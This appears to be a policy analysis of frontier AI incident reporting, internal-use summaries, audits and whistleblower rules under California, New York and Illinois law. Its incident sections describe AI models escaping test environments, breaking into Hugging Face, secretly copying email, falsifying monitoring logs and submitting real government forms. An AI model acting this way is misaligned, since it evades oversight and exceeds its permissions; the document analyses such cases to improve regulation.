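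A state official would see an empty file from both the second and third companies. None of the acts requires a developer to confirm that it made no assessments during the period. New York could probably add this requirement by regulation, and a one-line statement each quarter would take companies almost no effort. Lying in that statement would be risky for the third company, because the ban on materially false statements would probably cover it.

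The gap is wider in Illinois during 2027, because the state does not require a framework until 2028. A company that made no assessments would not have to send Illinois any summaries that year. If it had promised assessments in its California or New York framework, only those states could penalise it for breaking the promise.

The word "any" could also cover more than formal assessments. Suppose an engineer writes a two-page memo concluding that the company's new model could probably switch off its own monitoring and escape. If the memo counts as an assessment of catastrophic risk, the company must summarise it for the state. A broad reading would give officials earlier warnings but might discourage employees from writing such memos. The company could decide which documents to call assessments if the word were read narrowly.

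The acts do not specify how detailed a summary must be. A transparency report must cover the results of the developer's assessments and the involvement of outsiders, but the acts do not list required contents for internal-use summaries. A company might write only that it had assessed three models and found the risk acceptable. The state could object that this is not really a summary, but it has no express right to see the full assessment. DIGIT could try to fix this too, by setting out the required contents in a regulation.

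### Confidentiality and sharing

Companies have a good reason to want these summaries kept confidential. A useful summary might explain how a model got past the company's monitoring, which would help anyone trying to do the same. If the summary were public, the company's lawyers would probably remove such details. Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to be frank with the state but does not require them to be frank.

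Because the summaries are secret, outsiders also cannot check them the way the Midas Project checked OpenAI's published documents. Government staff would have to notice a misleading claim themselves, but neither New York's nor Illinois's act requires them to review the summaries, though both require officials to review developers' incident reports.

New York's confidentiality clause contains a drafting error. It exempts a report on internal use made "pursuant to" section 1421 from public-records requests, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A newspaper could argue that the exemption does not cover the summaries. A court would probably treat the wrong number as a slip, because the rest of the clause describes the summaries clearly and the act elsewhere requires a confidential way to submit them. The legislature could easily correct the error.

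New York lets DIGIT pass the summaries to other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general. DIGIT could perhaps also share them with the centre at Binghamton, because the centre belongs to a state university. That would give the centre some information about unreleased models. Illinois expressly allows its officials to share incident reports with other parts of government, but the clause does not mention internal-use summaries.

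*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing confidential safety reports between states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would suit New York, whose AI office is already part of a financial regulator, and would help states without their own reporting laws. However, New York's exemption applies only to its own public-records law. If DIGIT sent a summary to a state with no similar exemption, someone there might be able to obtain it unless another rule protected it. Before sharing anything, DIGIT may consider such risks and could require the other state to promise confidentiality.

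### California's first year

So far, only California has required developers to file internal-use summaries, because its act took effect in January 2026. A company on the default schedule would have sent about four by the end of that year, but public records do not show how many the Office of Emergency Services received, which companies sent them or what they contained. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and the act does not require the office to publish the total.

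The office's first annual report, due on 1 January 2027, may contain little about internal-use summaries, because the act only requires it to cover critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois let their agencies include any other information the agencies consider relevant to frontier model safety. Either state could therefore publish how many companies sent summaries and how many reported no assessments, without revealing what any company wrote.

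## Reporting a critical safety incident

A frontier developer of any size may have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state after it happens. This report is separate from internal-use summaries, which concern harm that a model might do. The definition of such an incident is narrow, and California officials concluded that it did not cover a July 2026 break-in at another company by OpenAI's models.

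### The four kinds of incident

All three states use the same definition, which California wrote first. It has four clauses, and an event has to meet only one of them:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
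- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

Under the clause on weights, a developer must report a theft only if it results in bodily injury, however valuable the model. The injury does not have to be serious, so a broken finger could be enough. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and could run it without any of the developer's safeguards, the developer would not have to tell any of the three states until someone was hurt. If criminals obtained the copy a year later and used it to attack a hospital, and a patient was injured, the theft would become reportable. But the developer might never learn that the attackers used its model, and any report would come too late to help the hospital prepare.

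It is unclear how much harm the clause on catastrophic harm requires. Suppose a model gives expert-level help to someone who releases a toxin in a railway station, and 12 people die, well short of the toll that makes a risk catastrophic. The developer could argue that the risk of mass death never materialised. The state could reply that the release took place and might foreseeably have killed more than 50 people, and that the clause requires only "harm", with no minimum. Under either reading, the clause does not cover an attack that the police stop in time.

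The acts do not define "loss of control". The clause applies only if someone is killed or injured, so it would not cover a model that left its test environment, copied itself to rented servers and ran there unnoticed for a month without hurting anyone, even though the developer had surely lost control of it. Financial loss does not count under this clause, although a loss above $1 billion might count as catastrophic harm. The clause also excludes a model that does what a criminal tells it, even if someone dies, because the model remains under its user's control.

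Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone suffers harm. Suppose a developer uses its own model to write software, and the model edits the monitoring logs to hide that it has given itself extra permissions. The developer must report this if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The clause would not apply if the model had openly ignored its instructions, or had deceived a customer instead of the developer.

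The exception for evaluations is useful because developers sometimes deliberately give a model a chance to deceive them, and they might run fewer of these tests if they had to report every model that did. However, the state may therefore not hear about some of the best evidence of deception, at least until a large developer summarises its risk assessments.

The developer must also make the first judgement of whether a risk has "materially increased", which is hard because the acts provide no measure or baseline. For example, OpenAI disclosed an episode on 18 November 2026 in which, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, one of its agents wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. The plan was deceptive, but it is unclear whether it was aimed at OpenAI's own controls or made a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI could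 reasonably have concluded that it did not have to report the episode.

### The wider definition in the original RAISE bill

The original RAISE bill would have required large developers to report "safety incidents". These included any known case of critical harm, which the bill set at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. They also included four kinds of lesser event, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm:

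- a frontier model acting autonomously in a way that no user had requested;
- theft, accidental release, malicious use or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

The table applies both definitions to some invented events.

| Event | Reportable under the current acts? | Reportable under the original RAISE bill? |
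|---|---|---|
| A foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Probably |
| A model runs on rented servers for a month, and nobody is hurt | Only if it deceived its developer and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably |
| Safeguards against help with biological weapons fail for a weekend, and nobody exploits this | No | Probably |
| A model outside anyone's control breaks one worker's wrist | Yes | Only with evidence of an increased risk of critical harm |

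New York's current definition of a critical safety incident is broader than the original bill's in one respect, because a single injury can be enough. But the original bill covered more of the possible warning signs of a disaster. The rewrite kept the bill's 72-hour deadline but replaced its definition with California's, so New York will receive reports quickly but probably won't receive many.

### When the deadlines begin

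The states count time from different moments.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Counted from when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has | learns enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and also the attorney general |

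Suppose a frontier model runs the forklifts in a warehouse, and the model's developer is subject to all three states' laws. On Monday 1 March 2027, monitoring software alerts the developer to unusual activity. At 9:00 on Wednesday, engineers confirm that the model stopped obeying its operators and that a forklift broke a worker's wrist. At 14:00 on Friday, the company's safety committee formally finds that this was a critical safety incident.

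Monday's warning probably does not start any of the deadlines, because unusual activity can have a harmless explanation. By Wednesday morning the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the 72-hour deadline is 9:00 on Saturday 6 March. The company could argue that New York gives it until 14:00 on Monday 8 March, 72 hours after the formal finding, because the act joins the two starting points with "or". But under that reading a company could delay its report by delaying the committee meeting, so Saturday is the cautious deadline. The act has no weekend exception of its own.

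The Illinois law does not mention a formal finding, so its deadline for sending the report to both recipients is also 9:00 on Saturday.

In California, the report is due on 18 March if the company discovered the incident on Wednesday, or on 20 March if it discovered it only when the committee reached its finding. The act does not define "discovering". The 15 days run from discovery, according to the text of the section on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, but the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident. The two deadlines could be months apart if a company is slow to notice an incident.

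All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a company with poor monitoring may have longer to report than one that notices problems immediately. The reporting sections do not require developers to look for incidents. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents, but smaller frontier developers do not need a framework.

### The 24-hour warning

If the developer learns that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. If the company learns at 15:00 on Thursday that the model still controls forklifts in a second warehouse, it must warn the authority by 15:00 on Friday, the day before its New York report is due.

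The 24-hour rule applies to a "critical safety incident", but loss of control counts as one only after it has caused death or injury. Read literally, the rule might not require a warning when a model has stopped obeying its operators but has not yet hurt anyone, even though a warning would be most useful then. A court might try to avoid such an odd result, and a sensible company would call the police anyway.

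It is also unclear whether the warning replaces the ordinary report. California and New York make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the 24-hour rule, so a company could argue that a call to the police is enough. That reading would defeat the purpose of the reporting system, because the police do not have to pass the information to the agency that reviews incidents. Illinois does not use the words "subject to". A cautious company would send both the warning and the report in every state.

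### What the report must contain

All three states must provide a way to report that covers four points:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement of what happened;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The company in the example could write: "On 1 March 2027, a model stopped obeying its operators, and a forklift under its control broke a worker's wrist. This was a loss of control that caused bodily injury. It did not involve internal use." These three sentences cover all four points. The company would not have to name the model, explain why it failed, or describe how it will prevent another accident. In New York, DIGIT could ask for some of this information through rulemaking.

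A short form makes sense for a report due within 72 hours, since the company may not yet know the cause, but the acts do not require a fuller report later. If the company learns a month afterwards that the same fault affects 40 other warehouses, it "may" amend its report, but it would have to file a new one only if the fault caused another critical safety incident.

Members of the public, including employees of a company that a model has attacked, can also report incidents. The agencies must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public. California and Illinois also encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold.

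The agencies can pass reports to other parts of government. Before doing so, officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York makes considering these risks optional, but requires DIGIT to consider sending the report to the attorney general.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing the hacking abilities of its models. The models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The Hindustan Times reports that the break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July. OpenAI later described the models' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation.

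According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that reached the same conclusion. The New York and Illinois acts had not yet taken effect, but would probably have led to the same result because they use the same definition.

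Three of the four clauses are fairly easy to rule out. No death or injury has come to light, which excludes the clauses on weights and loss of control. The damage also seems to have fallen far short of a catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called such events a "significant loss of control" and said that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Even if he is right, the act also requires an injury.

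Whether the clause on deception applies is more arguable. The models got past controls that OpenAI had set up to contain them. The exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, but OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack. The exception therefore arguably does not cover a model that escapes from a hacking test and attacks a real company.

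The state would still have to show that the models used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI. Breaking through a technical barrier is not necessarily deceptive, so the state would have a much better case if the models had disguised their traffic as ordinary test activity or falsified the logs. The state would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. An unsupervised cyberattack is one kind of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, so the break-in is relevant evidence, but OpenAI could reply that a break-in at one company does not make a loss of $1 billion or 50 deaths materially more likely.

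The state's conclusion is therefore defensible, though not the only possible one. It also leaves companies little reason to report similar incidents under the deception clause, since they can point out that officials did not treat the Hugging Face incident as reportable.

Another incident was even further from the threshold. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic told the government voluntarily. Nobody was hurt, and the applications had no obvious connection to a catastrophe.

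### Proposals to widen the definition

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin describes it as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the act. The company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". Its statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, defines these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to stop models bypassing a developer's internal controls.

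This proposal is broader than the current act because it does not require an injury, and the word "could" may also cover failed attempts. Its duty to monitor would also help because deadlines now begin only when a developer notices something. But the proposal closely fits the Hugging Face incident and would miss many others. It would not cover human hackers stealing a model's weights, because the model itself would have done nothing. It also would not cover the visa forms, since the State Department said that its systems were never compromised. The published wording does not specify a reporting deadline or who should receive the reports.

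Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, has argued that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to report within 72 hours, and it defined a safety incident much as the original RAISE bill did. Under that definition, the state could have argued that OpenAI's models had acted autonomously in a way nobody requested, and that this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It would not have had to prove that the models deceived OpenAI. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November and has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there, so any change to California's definition will probably need another sponsor.

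Newsom has since moved closer to Wiener's position. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to recommend how to expand reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (16 November), recommends reporting more kinds of incident and cutting the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In the forklift example, a 48-hour deadline counted from Wednesday morning would expire at 9:00 on Friday, a day before New York's.

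The report also recommends giving the state the power to order an emergency shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after each order and update its safety guidance based on what it learns. None of this is binding without new legislation. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with them quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law.

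### Broad or narrow

The strongest reason for a broad definition is that developers can learn as much from a near miss as from a disaster. A model that escapes without hurting anyone may use a weakness that would let a more capable model do serious damage. Other developers may have the same weakness. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that soon after the Hugging Face incident, developers identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Earlier reports might have led those firms to check sooner.

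Voluntary disclosure does not reliably fill the gap. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents from victims, independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies' own disclosures. A company may be less frank about an incident only it knows about than about one its victim has already made public.

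A narrow definition keeps the number of reports manageable. Suppose ten developers each run 5,000 tests of AI agents a month, and in one test in every thousand a model gets around some control. If every such case were reportable, the state would receive:

10 × 5,000 × 12 / 1,000 = 600 reports a year

If an official needed two days to review each report, the work would occupy between five and six full-time employees, who would spend most of their time on minor cases. Companies might also respond by running fewer tests or by describing failures so that they fall outside the definition.

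A definition based on effects outside the company would reduce these problems. If one in every hundred of those failures reached someone else's computer system, the state would receive six reports a year. The state could require those reports within days and a quarterly total of the other failures. Such a definition would have covered the Hugging Face incident without requiring anyone to prove deception or estimate the chance of a catastrophe. It would still miss dangerous conduct inside the developer's network, so the state would need another rule for serious failures there.

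A broader definition can also be harder to write. Commenting on a proposed federal framework in June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the reporting duty in a 2022 federal cybersecurity law. Four years after Congress passed that law, the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition. The state acts at least define the term, but "loss of control" and "materially increased" could lead to similar disputes.

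The current definition seems too narrow for its purpose. The legislatures justified incident reporting partly as a way to learn of dangerous abilities as they emerge, but most of the definition applies only after someone has been hurt. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) similarly concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also treats deciding which reports need urgent attention as an important choice for the state, a task that will become harder if the definition expands.

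Even a broad definition would leave out models below the compute threshold. Matias and Zhang point to a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models, running on local computers, could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another. They argue for independent incident reporting on open models and AI agents as well.

### Complying through a federal standard

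A developer may not have to follow the state's reporting rules if it follows an approved federal standard. The agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer then declares that it will comply by meeting that standard. This is optional, unlike preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

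| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the agency designate a standard? | No, it may do so by regulation | No, it may do so by regulation | Yes, on its website, if one qualifies |
| State duties that the standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | All duties under the act |
| Must the standard require independent audits? | No | No | Yes |
| Must the developer send the state copies of its federal reports? | No | Yes, at the same time | No |

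A federal standard does not have to require reports to the state, so if California designated one and a developer chose to follow it, the state might learn nothing directly about that developer's incidents. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send it copies of their federal reports. Illinois does not require copies, although a federal standard could replace far more of its act, including the framework and the transparency reports. This broad exemption is harder to obtain because the standard must require audits.

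Choosing the federal route can also make a developer's duties stricter. Suppose California designates a federal rule that requires reports within 48 hours. A developer that declares it will follow the rule but reports after 60 hours has violated California's act, even though the act's ordinary deadline is 15 days. A voluntary federal guideline could become binding in the same way. The developer can return to the state's rules by withdrawing its declaration, but withdrawing would probably not excuse a deadline it had already missed.

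None of the three states appears to have designated a federal standard by December 2026, and there may not yet be one that qualifies. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The next day, three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

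A state could designate voluntary practices, since the acts allow guidance documents, but only if the practices set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. General advice on preparing for an emergency would not be enough. The process Michael is designing is a more likely candidate in California and New York, depending on its final terms. Illinois could accept it only if the process also required independent audits.

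### Reporting under the EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. It sets deadlines for a first report according to the type of harm, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
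- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A developer that discovered the theft of its weights on a Wednesday would have until the following Monday to report it to the EU's AI Office. It would not have to report the theft to any of the three states unless someone was hurt. For a death, New York and Illinois allow three days, the EU's code allows 10, and California allows 15.

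The code also requires the developer to send updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the chain of events, the cause and the developer's response, as far as the developer knows them. The state acts don't require such updates or a final report after the first short report.

According to GovAI, OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face incident, although California did not require a report. But GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. The AI Office may therefore have to rely largely on the developer's account of what went wrong. GovAI says the voluntary investigations that followed the incident produced useful lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

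### The yearly reports on incidents

The public cannot request individual incident reports, so it must rely on yearly summaries from the agencies. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, New York's on 1 January 2028 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. Each must contain anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents officials have reviewed. The agencies must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

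California's Office of Emergency Services had not filed its first report by August 2026, according to the state's register of mandated reports (California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), and the report was still not due in December. It could be very short, because the office might have nothing to combine if no developer reported an incident that met the definition. If only one did, the office would find it hard to describe the event usefully without revealing the company.

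The first report may also omit the Hugging Face incident, since officials said it did not meet the threshold. The governor's November announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If the incident report for the same year lists none of them, legislators will be able to see how much the definition leaves out.

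## Checking the reports through audits and whistleblowers

Almost everything the three states receive comes from the developer. The developer runs the tests, summarises the results and decides whether an event counts as a critical safety incident. If a company reports that it tested a model for three weeks before release but stopped after two days, an official reading the transparency report would see nothing wrong. None of the acts gives officials a routine power to inspect a company's records.

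An outside auditor or a whistleblower (an employee who reports wrongdoing or danger) could discover the false claim. Only Illinois requires an audit. California and Illinois have special rules to protect whistleblowers at AI developers, while New York relies on its general employment law.

### The independent audit in Illinois

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, the same day as the duty to have a framework. A company that first became a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029 would have 90 days, until 1 April, before the duty applied to it. From then on, it would have to hire an auditor every year or face a civil penalty.

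The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, redactions and false statements. The audit doesn't cover the duties to register, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. An auditor who found an unreported critical safety incident would therefore not have to mention it, unless the company had also broken a promise in its framework about how it responds to incidents.

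The text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify if it had used such experts before. It would not need a licence, and the company would not need state approval for its choice of auditor.

Neither the company nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the fee depend on the result. Owning shares clearly counts as a financial interest, but the act does not specify whether a large, separate consulting contract would. It also does not require companies to change auditors every few years, or bar an auditor's staff from taking jobs at the company soon after the audit ends.

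The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act does not mention access to the model. If a company claimed that its model refused 95% of a set of questions about weapons, the auditor could ask for the test logs. It is less clear whether the auditor could insist on rerunning the test, though the company would struggle to refuse if its logs were incomplete.

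The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the company substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real authority over compliance;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they had and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
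- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed.

The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the attorney general. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A company that hired its auditor on 1 December 2028 and received the report on 31 March 2029 could wait until 30 April to publish, almost 16 months after the duty began.

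The two offices can request the report, but only with the company's redactions. A separate clause exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently expected them to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit. The company must keep its own unredacted copy while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

### Auditing compliance or judging safety

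Illinois auditors mainly check whether a company did what it promised. In the earlier example, a company promises in its framework to run a biology trial with 100 people and to delay release if those using the model complete twice as many tasks as those without it. An auditor could inspect the participants' records, recalculate the result and compare its date with the release date. The auditor would not have to judge whether 100 people were enough or whether the limit should have been lower. If another company had promised only "appropriate" tests, the auditor might find that it had complied after a much weaker trial.

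California has since written this distinction into law, in an act signed on 9 September 2026 that defines two roles (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An AI auditor checks the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An "independent verification organization" is an AI auditor that the state has recognised as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them. An independent verification organization could say that a trial was too small, even if the company had followed its framework perfectly.

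A compliance audit would still catch the company that stopped testing after two days, and it gives staff a reason to keep proper records. But it also adds to companies' incentive to write vague frameworks. The assessment of internal controls partly offsets this, because an auditor could report, for example, that the person responsible for safety had no power to delay a release, whatever testing the company had promised in its framework.

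### A shortage of auditors

Few organisations have experience evaluating frontier models. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) adds that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector.

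Ziosi and colleagues disclosed in their November study for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, that by publication one of the study's writers had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another had moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. These moves also suggest that the field is small. An auditor might similarly lose staff to the companies it audits.

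The shortage matters less for compliance audits than for technical evaluations. Suppose there are ten large frontier developers, and each audit takes six people four months:

10 × 6 × 4 = 240 person-months a year

That is 20 full-time staff, and many of them could be accountants or lawyers checking dates, approvals and records. Illinois also gave auditors about 18 months between the act's signing and the start of the duty. Judging whether every model was safe would take far more specialists and access to large amounts of computing power.

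The lack of agreed standards may be harder to fix than the shortage of auditors. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed a state register of AI auditors as "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging their work. Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards", but these come mostly from finance and don't cover how many people a biology trial needs. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

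### Companies that choose and pay their own auditors

Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the California law on the register, has warned that evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess can create a conflict of interest. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the work continues, CalMatters reported.

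The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result only partly removes an auditor's financial incentive to please the company. If a company pays an auditor $2 million a year, it can pay the full fee for a critical report and hire someone else the next year, and the auditor knows this before writing the report.

Supporters of audits reply that companies also pay for audits of their accounts. At the hearing that Citizen Portal covered, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition argued that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could build similar confidence in AI. The comparison is fair, but financial auditors work under professional standards and licensing rules that frontier AI auditors still lack. In Illinois, the main protection for now is publicity, because an auditor would damage its own reputation by signing a favourable report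 on a company later caught breaking its framework.

### Security limits on access

Developers have good reasons to control what auditors see, since an unredacted risk assessment on an auditor's stolen laptop could be dangerous. Having auditors read documents on the company's premises reduces that risk, but banning notes would make it hard for them to compare a 400-page test log with the published results.

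Limited access has already been a problem in voluntary evaluations. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) notes that METR described having only "limited access" in a 2024 evaluation. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Jackson's article covers, favoured outside evaluation partly because developers do not always volunteer information about their testing and security.

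Illinois at least gives auditors a legal right to the material they need. Auditors must also state what kind of information they reviewed, so readers should be able to tell when a report is based on summaries instead of the original test data and treat its conclusions with more caution, unless the company has redacted that part of the report.

### Audit requirements that legislators removed

Illinois kept a requirement for outside audits that legislators elsewhere gave up. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required such audits. SB 53 originally required them too, starting in 2030, but lawmakers dropped the requirement in 2025 to address opposition to the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

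An early version of New York's RAISE bill also seems to have included a yearly audit, but the act that takes effect in January 2027 does not include one. New York's new AI office, DIGIT, might use its rulemaking power to require developers to send it their Illinois audit reports. Ordering a separate audit for New York would be harder to justify as a "reporting or publication" requirement.

### California's laws on verifiers and auditors

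California added two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire them. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for recognising independent verification organisations. The agency must consider each applicant's technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence. A verifier may charge a reasonable market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result.

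The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier on grounds such as misleading statements, poor record-keeping or weak cybersecurity. Each recognised verifier must report every year on its methods and on any changes to its funding that affect its independence. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The act expressly does not require any developer to hire a verifier or undergo an audit, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, calls the system voluntary. A developer might still want an audit because of a clause on lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could use a careful audit as evidence that it had acted responsibly, while the injured person could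 point to recommendations the developer had ignored.

Some descriptions of SB 813 are out of date. GovBuddy's summary refers to a new state commission on AI standards and safety, but the enacted text on the same page does not create one.

The second law, AB 1405, sets rules for anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law. According to the official digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer or carry out covered audits. Auditors must give the company a signed report and may not seek a job with it during the audit. They also may not take on an audit if an interest or relationship is likely to impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general.

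These rules are stricter than those in Illinois in one respect, because they cover employment and business relationships as well as financial interests. But SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so a frontier developer could avoid the register by not commissioning an audit.

Newsom has brought the work forward. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that his September executive order requires the agency to publish the criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the register by 1 December 2027. Both dates fall before the Illinois audit duty begins. Illinois does not require auditors to be approved by California, but a developer could choose a California-approved verifier to help show that its auditor was competent.

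### Which employees the law protects

Employees can notice problems as they happen, between audits that may be a year apart. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a danger, and from using a contract or policy to prevent the report. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

An engineer who tests models for knowledge of biological weapons is clearly a covered employee, but an accountant who notices that the company never paid for an outside test it claimed to have commissioned probably is not. The accountant could still report a suspected violation under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place for all employees. But an employee outside the safety teams who sees a serious danger that involves no legal violation may have much less protection.

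A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee does not have to be right. In AGORA's copy of the act, the whistleblower rules define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, a wider group than frontier models. A safety employee at a frontier developer could therefore report a danger from a small distilled model, even though the company owes no transparency report for it. Illinois defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models only.

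### Whom employees may tell

In California, the protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists, outside evaluators and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' own reports. California's general whistleblower law may protect some reports to other government bodies. Illinois also protects reports to its emergency agency.

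Neither list includes auditors. If an Illinois auditor asked a safety engineer whether the company had skipped a test, the special protection would not expressly cover an honest answer. The engineer could report the same fact to the attorney general, but that is a much bigger step than answering an auditor's question. Adding auditors to the list would make the audit more useful.

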